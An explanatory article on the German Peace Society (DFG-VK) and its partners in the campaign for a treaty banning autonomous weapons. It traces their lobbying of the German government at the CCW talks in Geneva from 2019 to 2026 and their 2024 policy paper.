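# The German Peace Society (DFG-VK) and the "Killer Roboter stoppen" campaign against autonomous weapons

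## The German Peace Society, its partners and the weapons they want banned

The Deutsche Friedensgesellschaft – Vereinigte KriegsdienstgegnerInnen (DFG-VK), in English the German Peace Society – United War Resisters, is the oldest peace organisation in Germany. Since 2019 it has belonged to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once a person has switched them on. The campaign is called "Killer Roboter stoppen" in Germany, where DFG-VK works on it with two smaller groups, Facing Finance and the German branch of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF Germany). All three want the German government to argue for a binding ban at the UN talks in Geneva.

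### A pacifist society since 1892

Two Austrians, Bertha von Suttner and Alfred Hermann Fried, initiated the founding of the society in Berlin on 9 November 1892 (Grünewald, 2017). Both later received the Nobel Peace Prize. Military values dominated politics and society in Wilhelm II's Germany, but the early pacifists argued that states could settle their disputes by law, through arbitration tribunals and an international court. Some of the older members still accepted wars of defence, and a more radical wing prevailed over them in the 1920s. In 1933 the Nazi government imprisoned or killed leading members and drove others into exile. Pacifists refounded the society after the Second World War. It merged with one association of war resisters in 1968 and another about five years later, which gave it the second half of its name.

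The society has mostly been small. In a lecture for its 125th anniversary, Wette (2017) cited its own chronicles, which give 10,000 members in 1914, 4,000 in 1966 and nearly 12,000 in 1974. It had about 30,000 in the late 1920s. DFG-VK had 3,832 members on 1 July 2026, according to its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, the public list of those who lobby the German parliament or the federal government (*Deutsche Friedensgesellschaft*, 2026).

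The same entry describes DFG-VK's aim as a society and a politics without violence. An older English self-description by the group is more concrete, calling for comprehensive global disarmament and a Germany without armed forces, pursued only by means that exclude killing or injuring people. A ban on autonomous weapons is modest by comparison, since it would leave the Bundeswehr, the German military, with nearly everything it has. But groups that are not pacifist can support a ban too, and DFG-VK has found allies who would be unlikely to sign a call to abolish the army.

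Most of the society's work is on issues other than autonomous weapons. In the Bundestag register, DFG-VK names two specific legislative goals: a restrictive law on arms exports and no return of conscription. Autonomous weapons come up only in the list of eleven alliances and umbrella groups to which the society belongs, which includes the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, War Resisters' International, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) and an alliance against medium-range missiles in Europe. The society campaigns for all of these causes in much the same way, through information events, stunts for the press, public assemblies and meetings with politicians.

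### The partners and the German section

Facing Finance, a Berlin association with 11 members, urges banks, insurers and their customers not to invest in companies that profit from human rights violations, environmental damage, corruption or the manufacture of weapons that international law forbids. A treaty banning autonomous weapons would put them in that last category. In its entry in the Bundestag's register, *Facing Finance e.V* (2026), the association describes its lobbying as mainly about arms control, and specifically about autonomous weapons. It lists the campaign's German website, killer-roboter-stoppen.de, among its own sites.

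The only lobbyist the association names is Thomas Küchenmeister, a member of its board. He joined the campaign before DFG-VK did. *Campaign Delegation* (2018), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' list of the people it sent to the Geneva talks in April 2018, includes him and his colleague Vanessa Müller. When Facing Finance (2019) and other groups wrote to Foreign Minister Heiko Maas in March 2019, Küchenmeister signed as spokesman of Stop Killer Robots in Germany.

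WILPF Germany is the German branch of a women's peace organisation that was founded at a meeting in The Hague in 1915 and is now active in more than 40 countries. The branch had 170 members in June 2026. It studies how violence against women and minorities is connected to foreign and security policy. It is the only one of the three partners to register a ban on autonomous weapons as a legislative goal. Its entry in the Bundestag's register, *Internationale Frauenliga für Frieden und Freiheit* (2026), also lists German accession to the treaty banning nuclear weapons as a goal, and states that the branch pursues the autonomous weapons ban as part of Stop Killer Robots.

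These three make up the German section, meaning the coalition's German members when they act together. A wider group was involved in March 2019, when the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (CFFP) and 11 other German organisations called for a ban "as part of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", according to CFFP's *Deutsche Zivilgesellschaft fordert von Bundesregierung umgehende Unterstützung* (2019). The letter to Maas from the same month also has twelve signatories, including Facing Finance, WILPF Germany, DFG-VK, the CFFP, Human Rights Watch, Greenpeace, Oxfam and the Catholic aid agency Misereor. Signing the letter did not require membership, however, and DFG-VK itself signed nine days before it announced that it had joined the coalition.

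By May 2025 the German section had shrunk to its present three members. WILPF Germany's *Panel Discussion* (2025), an announcement for an evening event in Berlin, lists them as DFG-VK, WILPF Germany and Facing Finance. Stop Killer Robots' undated *Member organisations* includes the CFFP's German office, so the office may have stayed in the international coalition without taking part in the section's joint work.

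The coalition formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in 2013. It has "more than 250" members according to its own list, and 300 or more according to *SKR*, a profile on the jobs site Impactpool. Human Rights Watch coordinated it in its early years. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018) lists eleven members in the leadership: six international organisations, one regional network and four national groups. The German members share the coalition's central demand for a treaty and press their own government to support it.

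### What makes a weapon autonomous

"Killer robot" is a slogan. UN documents use "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), a term the German campaigners do not much like either. Elvin Çetin of DFG-VK and Jennifer Menninger of WILPF Germany wrote the section's November 2024 policy paper, *Feministische Außenpolitik in der Praxis*. They leave out the word "lethal" because such systems can also carry less deadly munitions and because the lack of human control troubles them whatever the warhead.

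The German Peace Society and its partners use the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) definition of autonomous weapons, and they note that most states also use elements of it. In its current wording, from the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, the definition covers weapons that, once a person has activated them, can "select and engage one or more targets" without further human intervention.

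A person activates or launches an autonomous weapon. Its sensors then scan the surroundings, and its software compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing to attack, such as the outline and heat of an armoured vehicle. If they match, the weapon strikes. The person has chosen a type of target and perhaps an area, but does not choose the particular object or know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, so a weapon with a crude sensor and a crude profile would also meet it.

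How much a person still controls is easiest to see with a loitering munition, a drone that circles over a set area in search of a target, then flies into it and explodes. Some are small quadcopters, others larger aircraft with a long range. Suppose the sensors of one such drone pick up a truck that fits the profile of a military vehicle. What happens next depends on how the army has set it up:

- The drone needs approval. It sends the picture to an operator and goes on circling until the operator releases the attack. If the operator does nothing, the truck drives on.
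- The operator has only a veto, which engineers call "human on the loop". The drone begins its attack by itself and the operator can break it off. An operator who is distracted, or unsure, or looking at another screen lets the attack go ahead.
- The drone needs neither. Nobody takes part after the launch, and if the truck is full of civilians, nobody is in a position to notice.

If the operator does nothing, the weapon does not strike in the first case but can in the second. A veto is useful only if the operator has time to use it and enough information to see that it is needed. An operator who oversees many drones at once will have little of either. Read literally, the ICRC's definition covers the second and third cases but not the first, since only in those two can the weapon strike without further human action.

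Many loitering munitions still need a person's approval to attack, but Çetin and Menninger point out that an army or a manufacturer can remove that step, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon. The airframe, sensor and warhead may stay the same, so it would presumably be hard to tell from the outside how a given drone will operate. This is a problem for any treaty that has to be verified. The Israeli Mini Harpy is already advertised as having a fully autonomous mode.

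There is also a military reason to remove the operator, whose approval has to travel over a radio link that an enemy can jam. The policy paper's example is the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that can find, identify and attack targets even when communications are blocked. Çetin and Menninger date the confirmation of its use to October 2023. Their other well-known case is weaker. In Libya in 2020, a Turkish Kargu-2 drone reportedly selected and attacked targets on its own. A UN report took up the incident, but how autonomous the drone was remains disputed, and wreckage alone cannot show whether an operator triggered an attack.

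Even the approval step can become a formality. The paper describes Lavender, software that the Israeli army used, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, to score each resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group. The scores fed into lists of targets. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because it does not fire and officers decide on the attacks, but Abraham reported that officers had blanket permission to act on its results without examining the underlying data. Çetin and Menninger want international rules to cover such systems too, but concede that experts and governments have not settled whether these systems belong in this debate.

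That is why the campaigners speak of "meaningful" human control. They mean that a person understands, directs and is accountable for each use of force, so a hurried click on "approve" would not count. Governments disagree about what the phrase requires, but the coalition bases its treaty proposal on it. According to Digital Watch's *Stop Killer Robots*, the treaty would ban autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control and all systems that use sensors to target people. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal under rules for their design, development and use. The loitering munition over the truck could be banned or regulated, depending on how it works and what its operator can know and do. If its target profile described people, the coalition would want it banned outright.

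### How the Geneva talks work

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 states parties. The convention is a framework whose rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, five so far, covering landmines, booby traps and incendiary weapons, among others. A ban on autonomous weapons within the CCW would most naturally be another protocol. The parties need consensus to adopt a protocol or even to open negotiations on one, and in practice a single state's objection is enough to block either step. Most of the detailed discussion takes place in a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met on autonomous weapons since 2017. The group can only make recommendations, and the parties have never given it a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Its best-known product is a set of eleven non-binding guiding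 principles from 2019, which include that the law of war applies in full to these weapons and that people cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine.

The CCW's review conference of November 2026 showed the effect of the consensus rule. Halfway through, the Stop Killer Robots coalition counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank over the last two days, until at half past three on the Saturday morning "negotiate" was replaced by "elaborate" because Russia would not accept "negotiate". The states agreed to elaborate "an instrument", again by consensus, and left open whether it will be legally binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous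 weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that the diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

No single state can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, with 152 states voting for it, including Germany, four against and eleven abstaining. In the resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and write a report.

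## Joining the campaign in 2019 and the dispute over Germany's position in Geneva

When DFG-VK joined Stop Killer Robots in March 2019, Germany's governing parties had already promised twice to outlaw autonomous weapons. In their 2013 coalition agreement, the Christian Democrats (CDU and CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) wrote that Germany would work to outlaw, under international law, "fully automated" weapons that take the decision to use force away from people. In 2018 they rejected autonomous weapons outside human control and added, "We want to outlaw them worldwide." The 2018 passage does not mention international law, and the German verb for "outlaw", *ächten*, can also mean to condemn or shun, so a diplomat could read it as a promise of something less than a treaty.

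In public, Foreign Minister Maas (2018) asked the UN General Assembly to support "our initiative to ban fully autonomous weapons – before it is too late!" (*Speech by Foreign Minister Maas at the general debate*). In Geneva, though, Germany was not proposing a ban. In 2017 it and France had suggested a political declaration, a joint statement that is not legally binding. Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) explained in *Präventive Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme*, a study for the Berlin think tank SWP, that such a text could set down principles like human control and describe how states should apply them. Human Rights Watch (2019) noted that by then 28 states had called for a ban and Austria, Brazil and Chile had formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument, but Germany did not join them.

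France and Germany also wanted different things from their declaration. Germany saw it as a first step, according to Dahlmann and Dickow, but France had shown no openness to binding law as the next one. At the April 2018 session in Geneva, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018).

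### Why DFG-VK joined, and how Maas defended the declaration

On 19 March 2019, six days before the next round of talks, DFG-VK announced that it was joining the campaign. In its press release, *Killer Roboter stoppen!*, the society quoted both coalition agreements, demanded that the government act on them, and said it was joining to increase the pressure. Marius Pletsch, who represents DFG-VK in the campaign, called the government's course worrying and possibly counterproductive. He argued that non-binding declarations would lead to nothing and that "the first step threatens to be the last". He believed the government had the chance to obtain a binding ban at the UN and wanted it to speak up clearly for one in Geneva.

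Pletsch also criticised two Franco-German arms projects: the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a combat aircraft that is to fly with drones, and the Main Ground Combat System (MGCS), a tank. Companies were already testing drone swarms for them, and the plans included highly autonomous components. DFG-VK did not specify which functions it meant, and autonomous components do not necessarily make either project an autonomous weapon, since a drone can keep formation by itself without choosing what to shoot at. But the projects gave both governments an interest in which weapons a future treaty would prohibit.

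According to DFG-VK, Maas argued that a declaration would bring in states that clearly opposed a ban, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Turkey, Israel and Australia. Four days before the press release, he had told an arms control conference in Berlin that he wanted to establish "effective human control over all lethal weapons systems" as an international principle, which he called a major step towards a global prohibition (Maas, *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the conference*, 2019). DW's *Resistance to killer robots growing* (2019) reported that the government favoured a softer text as a tactic to keep the United States in the talks.

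This position was reasonable because any ban within the CCW required consensus, and the United States and Russia had both said in November 2018 that they would not support negotiations. Dahlmann and Dickow also thought a compromise was more likely than a treaty. But they warned that a declaration might halt further negotiations, and that someone would then have to keep up the political pressure. Their warning is close to Pletsch's objection, although they wanted Germany to keep working within the CCW.

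### The letter, the Berlin meeting and the Bundestag event

The campaign put its case to Maas before his conference, in a letter dated 10 March 2019 and addressed only to him. Thomas Küchenmeister of Facing Finance signed for the campaign, and Michael Schulze von Glaßer, political managing director of DFG-VK, signed for the society. Besides the groups named in the first section, the twelve signatories included the aid agencies Brot für die Welt and terre des hommes, the environmental group Urgewald, and the researcher Jürgen Altmann for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC).

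They asked Germany to call explicitly for a binding ban, or for negotiations on one, and to adopt a national moratorium on autonomous weapons until a treaty existed. They doubted that a declaration would draw in the United States, Russia or Israel anyway, and argued that it contradicted the coalition agreement. They quoted a promise to outlaw such weapons under international law, but that wording comes from the 2013 agreement, which the vaguer 2018 agreement had replaced.

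The signatories could cite an unlikely ally, the Federation of German Industries (BDI), which had also called for a binding ban even though its members include arms manufacturers such as Rheinmetall. The German Informatics Society, a computer scientists' association with 20,000 members, had called for one too. In an Ipsos survey cited by Human Rights Watch, 72 percent of Germans opposed autonomous weapons and 14 percent supported them. Dahlmann and Dickow are wary of polls on this subject because the questions are often leading, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a wide margin.

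On 21 March the CFFP announced the twelve organisations' joint call for a ban but did not name the other eleven. The letter also had twelve signatories, so it and the joint call may be the same text, or at least the work of the same groups. DFG-VK signed the letter and probably also signed the joint call.

The international coalition opened its first global meeting since 2014 on the same day. It had chosen Berlin partly because it saw a chance that the German government would take the lead, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2020). Campaigners in boiler suits posed at the Brandenburg Gate with a life-sized robot called David Wreckham. Küchenmeister then chaired a press conference with the roboticist Noel Sharkey and Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for campaigning against landmines. Williams thought that anyone waiting for the United States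 to support a ban would wait forever. Sharkey said that non-binding declarations gave opponents of a ban "perfect cover", as DW reported.

About 200 people came to a public event that evening, and nearly 100 campaigners spent the next two days in workshops on lobbying, press work and building national campaigns. Pletsch is listed as a participant for those two days. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots mentions no role for DFG-VK at the Brandenburg Gate or the press conference, and credits German staff and volunteers of the anti-nuclear campaign ICAN with organising the meeting. It also says DFG-VK joined after the meeting. The society had announced its accession beforehand, perhaps before the formalities were complete.

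The evidence is even thinner for the event outside the Bundestag in February 2020: a photograph in Human Rights Watch's *Digital Diplomacy Keeps Pressure on Killer Robots Challenge* (2020), with a caption that mentions artists and activists but no German organisation. DFG-VK may well have been there. Its spokesman Jürgen Grässlin spoke outside the Bundestag that month, but at a rally against arms exports (Grässlin, *Rüstungsexporte?*, 2020).

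According to Dahlmann and Dickow, the full Bundestag had not debated autonomous weapons by the end of 2018. The Greens and the Left later introduced motions asking the government to work for a worldwide ban, but the other parliamentary groups voted them down, as the news site netzpolitik.org reported under the heading *Killer Roboter stoppen!*.

### The August 2019 session

DFG-VK first attended the Geneva talks in August 2019. Pletsch represented the society and described the session in the magazine of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2019), an antimilitarist research group in Tübingen. The expert group had to agree on a report for the states parties' November meeting. It had only seven days of formal meetings that year because Russia had pushed for fewer days. Delegates argued over single words and punctuation marks, and Pletsch watched the text get weaker.

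The biggest loss was the passages that explicitly mentioned human control, which the group removed after the United States made clear that it would not support a report containing the phrase. The descriptive part of the report still mentioned a legally binding instrument. In the recommendations, the group only proposed using further legal, technical and military expertise to clarify and consider "aspects" of a framework for these weapons.

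The delegations also disagreed about how many days to meet over the next two years. Most wanted 30, Russia wanted 20, and 25 was the compromise. At one point the draft was going to record that one party proposed 20 days and others 25 or 30, but the group left the number in square brackets for the states parties to settle in November. Even Russia's figure would have meant more days a year than in 2019, but the group needed consensus on every sentence, which takes a lot of time. The Russian delegation also asserted that autonomy was not a central feature of autonomous weapons, which Pletsch considered its low point.

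Katja Keul, an opposition member of the Bundestag for the Greens, also attended from 19 to 21 August and spoke to both the German delegation and the campaigners. Keul (2019), in *Reisebericht UN-Abrüstungskonferenz in Genf*, confirms that American resistance kept "human control" out of the final document. She also reports that on the last day many states, including France and the United Kingdom, tried again to keep the phrase, and that to her disappointment the German negotiators did not support them, which is more damaging to Germany than anything in Pletsch's account.

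France and the United Kingdom had both rejected a new treaty the year before. Human control was also the core of the Franco-German declaration, and Maas had said in March that he wanted to establish this principle. German diplomats may have concluded that they could not keep the phrase and tried to save the rest of the report. Keul left before the final night of negotiations, so she may have missed a later German intervention. Still, her account makes it hard to believe that Germany was using the softer approach to win over the United States on the point that mattered most.

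Afterwards Susanne Baumann, the Foreign Office's disarmament commissioner, welcomed the "strong result" on Twitter and called for work towards a comprehensive "normative framework". Pletsch thought that phrase could mean everything or nothing. He noted that Germany had rarely said anything of substance during the session except to emphasise the technology's possible benefits. For instance, it had argued for keeping a passage that he found full of techno-optimism.

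Keul was less critical. She thought it made sense to keep working with all the states as long as nobody had broken off the talks, and that Germany should join separate negotiations on a ban if the CCW process failed. The ICRC, which has no arms industry to protect, was not yet calling for a ban treaty either. One of its representatives had told her that landmines and cluster munitions were existing weapons that a treaty could clearly define, whereas civilian developers were writing the algorithms relevant to autonomous weapons, often for good purposes.

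### A definition that few weapons would meet

Pletsch's most technical objection was to Germany's definition of "autonomous". In Geneva, he wrote, Germany had distinguished automated systems, which it considered acceptable, from autonomous ones, which it wanted to outlaw. To count as autonomous, a system had to reason, assess and respond to a changing situation without relying on a set of predefined goals, and choose the best way to reach its objective. The definition also included the ability to learn and "self-awareness".

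A loitering munition that circles over a truck and needs no human approval after launch is autonomous by the ICRC's definition. Although the distinction makes no difference to the people in the truck, the German definition would probably class the weapon as automated, because it compares its sensor data with a profile that people wrote in advance, need not learn anything in flight, and has no self-awareness.

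A ban based on this definition would cover machines that nobody could build in the foreseeable future, but not those already in development. Pletsch suspected that this suited Germany because it could then treat FCAS and MGCS, both of which are to operate with unmanned vehicles or aircraft, as unobjectionable. He had no direct evidence of this motive. Under such a demanding definition, almost any army could say that it neither had autonomous weapons nor planned to introduce them. Pletsch quoted Brigadier General Gerald Funke, who said in 2019 that the Bundeswehr had only remote-controlled and automated weapons and no plans to introduce autonomous ones.

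Pletsch also saw a contradiction with the 2013 coalition agreement, in which the parties had objected to "fully automated" weapons, the category that Germany now accepted. The 2018 agreement used "autonomous" instead. Dahlmann and Dickow treat this as a switch to the more common term, and it was probably no more than that, but it made the narrower reading possible.

The narrow definition responds to a real problem. Some air defence systems already select and attack targets without human intervention in simple, uncluttered surroundings. A broad definition could force states to give up such weapons, which most CCW members, including Germany, did not want. Pletsch himself cites a count of 381 existing systems with some autonomous functions. But a treaty could deal with the problem in other ways. Dahlmann and Dickow discuss a cut-off date that would exempt older systems, although software updates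 could later make an exempt weapon more autonomous. They prefer to ask how much control a person has at each stage of an attack, which avoids having to decide how advanced a machine must be to count as autonomous.

Like Germany, China wanted a narrow definition. In April 2018 it wanted to cover only lethal weapons that were totally autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves, according to Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme. In *Short ICRAC Statement at the April 2018 CCW GGE*, Sharkey (2018) warned the same meeting against chasing definitions "down the rabbit hole of AI", since that would distract states from the key issues.

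It is unclear how official the German definition was. Dahlmann and Dickow wrote in January 2019 that Germany still lacked even a working definition and urged the defence ministry to write one. In the talks, the diplomats may have offered a description that the government as a whole had never adopted.

### Whether the first step led to a second

Pletsch noted with approval that by October 2019 the government no longer seemed to be pushing the declaration with much energy. On 15 November the 125 states parties adopted the guiding principles, which included "a large number of the proposals" from the Franco-German draft of the declaration, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles relating to the use* (2019). Maas called this a big step closer to a worldwide ban.

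Maas had a point, because the United States and Russia had accepted a common text on autonomous weapons even though they refused to negotiate a treaty. Pletsch's prediction that non-binding statements would lead to nothing was therefore too sweeping. But the text was modest. The Foreign Office's summary mentions human responsibility and "human control in chains of command", which is a weaker demand than control over each weapon and each attack. The expert group had also agreed on a list of "possible" guiding principles in August 2018, so Maas was partly celebrating the formal adoption of existing work.

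The second step did not follow. In November 2019 the states also agreed to draft a normative framework by 2021, and in April 2020 Germany hosted an online meeting on the subject with more than 70 countries, as Human Rights Watch reported. But the states parties have never given the expert group a mandate to negotiate a treaty, so Pletsch was nearly right on this point.

The declaration did not necessarily cause the delay, because Russia and the United States could have blocked a treaty just as easily if Germany had become the 29th state to call for a ban. The campaigners answered that Germany had more influence than this implies and that other European governments would follow its lead. Nobody can say whether they were right, because Germany did not call for a ban.

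In March 2019 Pletsch said that Germany could obtain a binding ban at the UN talks in Geneva. By October, after watching a session, he thought that American and Russian obstruction made a ban impossible within the CCW. He now wanted Germany to leave the Geneva talks and negotiate a treaty with willing states.

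## The 2024 policy paper and the campaign's demands

By 2024 the German government publicly supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, so the campaign no longer had to argue about whether a political declaration was enough. It now complained that Germany did too little to bring about a treaty. Çetin and Menninger, who wrote the German section's policy paper of November 2024, call the government's approach defensive. They argue that the government put too little pressure on other states and preferred to be a donor and bridge-builder, partly to protect its economic interests.

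### Holding the government to its feminist foreign policy

The paper compares what Germany did about autonomous weapons with what it had promised. In March 2023 the Foreign Office, then under Annalena Baerbock of the Greens, published guidelines for a feminist foreign policy. Sweden had announced the first such policy in 2014 and has since dropped it. The Swedish policy aimed to improve women's and girls' rights, representation and access to resources. Baerbock's ministry adopted these aims and also promised to change entrenched power structures and to help other groups that face discrimination.

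Çetin and Menninger rely on three of the guidelines. Guideline 1 is a promise to strengthen humanitarian arms control and protect everyone from inhumane weapons, and they argue that autonomous weapons are inhumane because control and responsibility are so hard to establish. Under guideline 5, the use of AI should not discriminate. Guideline 10 commits the ministry to involving civil society, citizens and foreign partners in making policy.

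The 2024 policy paper also discusses the position paper that Germany sent to the UN Secretary-General on 24 May 2024. Germany's submission does not mention feminist foreign policy or UN Security Council Resolution 1325 on women, peace and security. Germany praised the regional conferences on autonomous weapons in the Philippines, Trinidad and Tobago, and Sierra Leone, but the Foreign Office had not officially attended any of them. It did attend a large conference in Vienna in April 2024, but by November it had not endorsed the final declaration.

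The paper's own comparison with Canada shows a weakness in this approach. Canada's submission cited both its feminist foreign policy and Resolution 1325, but Canada did not support a binding treaty, while Germany did. A government can evidently adopt feminist language without supporting a treaty, or support one without adopting the language. Still, campaigners were not alone in charging the ministry with inconsistency. IFSH (2024), a peace research institute in Hamburg, had found its feminist line on disarmament contradictory in many places and guided by what was politically possible at the time.

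Germany's feminist foreign policy ended in May 2025, six months after the paper came out, when Johann Wadephul of the CDU succeeded Baerbock and described his foreign policy as led by security, interests and the economy. IMI, the research group in whose magazine Pletsch had described the 2019 talks, called the end abrupt. The German section still presented the paper in Berlin on 25 May. Çetin and Menninger's *Feminist Foreign Policy in Practice* (2024), a short English version, addresses the same ten recommendations to governments in general. The appeal to consistency had lost most of its force in Germany because Wadephul had not promised a feminist foreign policy, but most of the demands do not depend on that appeal.

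### The demands

The central demand is a binding treaty based on the two-tier approach, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended in 2023 and wanted states to adopt by 2026. As Çetin and Menninger summarise it, the first tier would ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control or oversight and cannot be used in accordance with the law of war. The second tier would regulate all other autonomous weapons. If a weapon must meet both conditions in the first tier to be banned, an army could keep one that no person controls, provided it used the weapon lawfully, for example against warships far from any civilians.

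Germany already supported a two-tier approach, so the paper calls for it to develop that approach in more detail and to add a ban on systems that target people, however accurate their sensors are. Such a ban would not protect people inside a truck that fits the profile of a military vehicle.

Çetin and Menninger also want Germany to define human control more precisely. Two years later, Marxsen's legal analysis, *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* (2026), still found that the concept needed a sharper definition. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), a research paper for a member of parliament, breaks the concept down into criteria: people must understand the system, be able to predict and monitor what it does, and be able to intervene in time to make a difference, and it must be possible to hold someone responsible.

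The next demand is for a national directive that sets legal and ethical standards for these weapons. Germany could issue it without waiting for anyone else. In 2024 Çetin and Menninger saw no concrete German laws or measures of this kind. The defence ministry has since written guidelines on human control, and the Bundeswehr has adopted an AI concept. Wiegold (2026) reports in *UN und Rotes Kreuz dringen auf Regeln für autonome Waffensysteme* that the concept includes "context-dependent" human control. That phrase leaves open how much control each context requires.

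The paper calls on Germany to lead efforts toward a UN General Assembly resolution aimed at a binding treaty. German leadership did not secure a commitment to a binding instrument in the Pact for the Future, a declaration that all UN members adopted in September 2024 after negotiations led jointly by Germany and Namibia. The first draft urged states to create a binding instrument on autonomous weapons quickly. The final text only urges them to continue their discussions in the existing framework as a matter of urgency, without settling what kind of instrument will result. However, the Pact needed the agreement of nearly every state, while a resolution needs only a majority.

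Çetin and Menninger also ask the government to meet regularly with civil society and to help poorer states that cannot afford to send experts to Geneva. They want Germany to pay for training and to take part officially in regional conferences. Earlier conferences had raised subjects that the German position paper left out. In Manila, small island states worried that autonomous submarine warfare would damage the sea they depend on for their livelihoods. In Sierra Leone, the main concern was that armed groups would get hold of the weapons.

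The other five recommendations are to include autonomous weapons in Germany's action plan for Resolution 1325, fund research on gender and algorithmic bias, talk more with citizens, raise the subject at feminist foreign policy forums, and support programmes for young people.

### Responsibility, bias and people as data points

The argument from responsibility rests on the premise that somebody must answer for every attack. If an autonomous weapon hits a school bus, the commander can say that the attack was unforeseeable, and the programmer can say that somebody else launched the weapon. States agreed in the 2019 guiding principles that people remain responsible, and an army could hold the commander liable for whatever the weapon does. But a court may hesitate to convict an officer who could not have known what would happen. The argument is therefore strongest against unpredictable weapons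 and weaker against one that searches a small, empty area for tanks.

The second argument is about bias in recognising targets. Citing the researcher Heather Mattie, Çetin and Menninger explain that bias can enter an algorithm at every stage, from data collection to use. Face recognition software from a rich country might pick out the wrong people in a war elsewhere because of their skin colour, or a weapon might mistake a disabled person's behaviour for a threat. Researchers have demonstrated bias by skin type and gender in AI systems, but the paper gives no case in which such bias caused an autonomous weapon to attack the wrong person.

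Better data and testing might reduce the problem. Germany had joined Ireland and eight other states in a working paper on bias that proposed technical remedies. Çetin and Menninger welcome the paper but think these remedies are not enough, because a machine does not understand the social situation in front of it. They may be right, but human soldiers are biased too, and anyone who wants to ban the weapons on this ground would have to show that the machines do worse.

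The third argument concerns what Çetin and Menninger call digital dehumanisation. A weapon that compares a person with a target profile treats that person as a set of measurements, and nobody considers whether this human being should die. If the premise holds, even a perfectly accurate weapon would be wrong, which makes this the best of the three arguments for banning all systems that target people. A critic could reply that artillery crews also fire at coordinates without seeing anyone. With artillery, however, a person has decided to fire at that place at that time, and readers will disagree about how much this matters to the people being shelled.

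The paper also includes a more speculative idea, taken from the writer Ray Acheson, that armies could program machines to commit sexual violence and that the machines would feel no empathy or doubt. This idea, which the paper itself treats as a thought experiment, adds little to the case for a treaty.

### Targeting software that is not a weapon

Most of the paper's evidence about people as data points comes from Lavender, the Israeli scoring software, and two related programs. None of the three is an autonomous weapon. According to Yuval Abraham's reports, Lavender bases its scores on data such as communication patterns and social media activity. Where's Daddy? raises an alert when a listed person comes home. Habsora mostly identifies buildings, and reportedly helped to produce about 1,000 targets in the first week of the attacks and 22,000 by 11 December 2023. People checked the targets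 only superficially.

Samnick (2026) writes in *Warum es einen internationalen Stopp für KI-Waffensysteme braucht* that an officer using Lavender needs just under 20 seconds and a few clicks to turn a person into a target. That leaves the officer hardly any time to examine why the software selected that person. If a treaty covered only weapons that attack without human action, an army could comply by having someone make those clicks. This is the best reason for a treaty to cover such software as well. Çetin and Menninger add that such software speeds up war and increases the number of victims.

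There are practical reasons against a rule broad enough to cover Lavender. It might also cover the software from the American company Palantir and the German company Helsing that Ukraine uses to analyse data and find possible targets, which soldiers then select. Governments that support Ukraine would be unlikely to accept such a rule. A wider scope would also give opponents in Geneva more to argue about. The law of war already requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, so careless use of Lavender could be illegal without a new treaty.

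A treaty could try to avoid the problem by regulating how a person approves an attack, including the time and information available, whatever the software is called. The paper does not go into this much detail. It calls for international rules to cover targeting software, but this is not among its ten recommendations. The German section has continued to address the topic, and its May 2025 panel in Berlin covered decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons.

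### Whether to leave Geneva

In 2019 Pletsch wanted Germany to leave the CCW talks. Çetin and Menninger more cautiously criticised the government for not even proposing other forums, but their argument supports much the same conclusion.

The consensus rule is the first obstacle, since the states that gain most from autonomous weapons have the most reason to block negotiations. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed that the November 2026 review conference open negotiations, but the conference agreed only to more talks. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International, who called the result "pushing the can down the road for two more years."

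The paper cites the researcher Ishmael Bhila, who argues that heavily armed states dominate the CCW talks and that the results do not adequately reflect the concerns of smaller states. Few poorer countries can attend and speak. Russia in particular regularly objects to the presence of outside groups, and these groups have occasionally had to leave the room.

States can negotiate a weapons ban outside the CCW and its consensus rule, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on landmines without banning them, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, which they signed in 1997. After the CCW parties failed to agree on negotiations over cluster munitions in 2006, Norway started a similar process, which led to a treaty in 2008. In both cases, campaigners worked with middle-sized states.

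Çetin and Menninger themselves cite a third precedent, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The General Assembly opened those negotiations by a vote, and nearly every state in the world is a member. It could do the same for autonomous weapons. Its votes so far suggest that a majority might be available:

| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | What the Assembly did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Asked the Secretary-General for a report on states' views |
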